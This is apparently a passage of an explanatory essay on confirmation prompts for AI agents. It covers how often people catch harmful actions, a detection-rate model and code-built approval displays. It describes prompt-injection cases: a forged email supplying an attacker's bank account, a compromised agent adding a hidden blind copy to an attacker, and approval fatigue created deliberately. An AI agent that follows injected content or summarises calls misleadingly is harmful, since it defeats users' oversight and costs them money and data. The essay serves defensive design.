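Another group set rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, but approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups aren't fully comparable, because participants with rules saw only the actions they had set to "ask". Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that people automatically judge better when they see fewer prompts.

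People notice even less when they are not given a specific request to approve. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with compromised agents, including a travel agent that inflated a competitor's price. When participants saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed a problem. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20 per cent, and even an alert that interrupted suspicious output raised it to only 25 per cent.

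Expertise may not help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The developers reported their own habits, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

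There is still little evidence on wrong arguments. None of these studies measured how many people notice when one account number, amount or file path is changed in an otherwise correct request. Harmful requests were also far more common in the studies by Hossain and Yan than in ordinary use, which probably made participants more alert.

### How detection falls as prompts accumulate

Suppose 50 people each run 200 agent sessions in a year, and each session produces 100 approval prompts. One session in 100 includes one harmful prompt, which is equally likely to appear at any point in the session. Together they see a million prompts a year, and 100 of those are harmful.

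Now assume, roughly following Anthropic's experiment, that people refuse 17 per cent of harmful requests among the first 50 prompts in a session and 5 per cent after that. Their average detection rate is

(50 × 17% + 50 × 5%) / 100 = 11%

so they stop 11 harmful actions and let 89 run. At 16.3 seconds each, the median for the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study, a million prompts take about 4,500 hours. That is roughly 410 hours of clicking for each harmful action stopped. Real users probably click faster, but then they are also reading less.

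If code can recognise 80 harmless prompts in each session and approve them automatically, only 20 remain, and the detection rate rises to 17 per cent. This saves four-fifths of the time but stops only six more harmful actions. Code that also blocks harmful calls makes far more difference. If *H* is the number of harmful calls, *b* the share that code blocks and *d* the share of the rest that people refuse, then

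harmful calls that run = *H* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *d*)

| Arrangement | Prompts | Harmful calls blocked by code | Harmful calls refused by people | Harmful calls that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 1,000,000 | 0 | 11 | 89 |
| Approve 80 harmless calls per session automatically | 200,000 | 0 | 17 | 83 |
| Also block 90 per cent of harmful calls | About 200,000 | 90 | 1.7 | 8.3 |

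To get the same result without any blocking, people would have to refuse almost 92 per cent of the harmful requests, far more than they did in any of the studies above.

Hossain and colleagues tested letting the code behind their display block actions without asking a person. The code tracked which data had gone into each file and checked this against the user's restriction. With one small open model, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. They suggest asking people to decide mainly when the code lacks the evidence to do so. Such requests would be rarer, and the person would have a reason to look closely.

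An attacker who controls the agent can also create fatigue deliberately by sending repeated confirmation requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined software that developers use to run agents and found no limit on the number of requests within a run in any of the seven systems where this could be measured. A limit per session and a lockout after several refusals are easy to add, though they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

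### What the request should show

Suppose the customer asks the bank's assistant to pay the Halden invoice, and the forged email has supplied account ZK-9914. If the model writes the summary for the customer to confirm, it may write "Pay Halden Plumbing's March invoice, 480 euros". The customer would recognise that as the payment they wanted. Because the model treats the forged account as Halden's, its summary repeats the error and omits the account number, the only value that could reveal it.

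Code should therefore produce the display from the tool call and the bank's own records:

```text
You wrote:    "pay the March invoice from Halden Plumbing"
Amount:       480.00 euros    Source: email
To account:   ZK-9914         Source: email
Difference:   your saved account for Halden Plumbing is HP-2071
Undo:         not possible once the payment is sent
```

The first line lets the customer compare the call with their own words. The sources come from a record like the one FIDES keeps. The code can produce the fourth line by searching the request for the names of saved payees and comparing the account numbers. If Halden were a new payee, that line could show only that the bank had no account on record.

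The last line shows the customer how much depends on the answer. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the responses about what would justify giving agents more autonomy were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. If the code can make an action reversible, for example by holding an email for ten minutes, it may not need a confirmation step.

Kodathala and colleagues compared a description written by the agent with a card that code produced from the call. In their example, the user wants to email a report to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all refused it when shown the card, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks tested, the models caught 30 per cent with the description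 and 98 per cent with the card. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, and a person who has already answered dozens of prompts may read less carefully than a model.

The confirmation prompt has to let the user see the whole value. In the WhatsApp attack, the stolen chats were out of view. The code can put a long message behind a button if it immediately shows every recipient and the message's length.

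The approval should also apply only to the call the person saw. Kodathala and colleagues cite European payment rules as a precedent. For remote payments, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the authentication code. In four of the eight agent systems where they could test this, the call could change after approval. Code can prevent this by storing the call before asking for approval, then running only the stored version.

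Showing users the exact arguments is less useful for shell commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and recompiles a program. Its effect depends on files in the project, so the same text can be safe in one folder and destructive in another. The paper's system, CAPER, runs the command in isolation and records its effects, as Flowsh does, but a language model decides whether to keep them. A confirmation prompt could use the same record to show users which files the command changed.

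### When the user is the attacker

So far the person approving the call has been the one who could lose from it, but at the shop's refund desk the customer stands to gain. If the assistant asks "Refund 480 euros to your account?", a customer who is owed 48 will confirm. A clearer display would not help, because the customer already knows what the call will do.

The Instagram tool made a similar mistake when it sent a verification code to an address the attacker had supplied. Kodathala and colleagues describe another case, from a study in which researchers attacked live agents. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the outsider who had requested the reset.

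Michael and Roesner note that a customer-service agent can't base a user's permissions on what that user wants. Of the 21 research proposals they reviewed for letting users control an agent's permissions, only one considered malicious users, so most research on confirmation doesn't apply to the refund desk.

The person who confirms should have authority over whatever the action puts at risk, and should answer through a channel the requester doesn't control:

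| Action | Who loses if it is wrong | Who should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from the customer's own account | The customer | The customer |
| Refund larger than the order record supports | The shop | An employee who may approve refunds |
| Reset link to a new email address | The account's owner | The owner, through a device already on file |
| Trip price reduced to $0 | The travel company | A manager who has logged in |

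An employee can tire of confirmation prompts as easily as a customer can, so the shop's code should pay the 48 euros automatically if the order record supports it and send only the exceptions to a person. That person should see the amount on the order record and whether a manager's approval is on file, so they don't have to rely on the assistant's summary of what the customer said.
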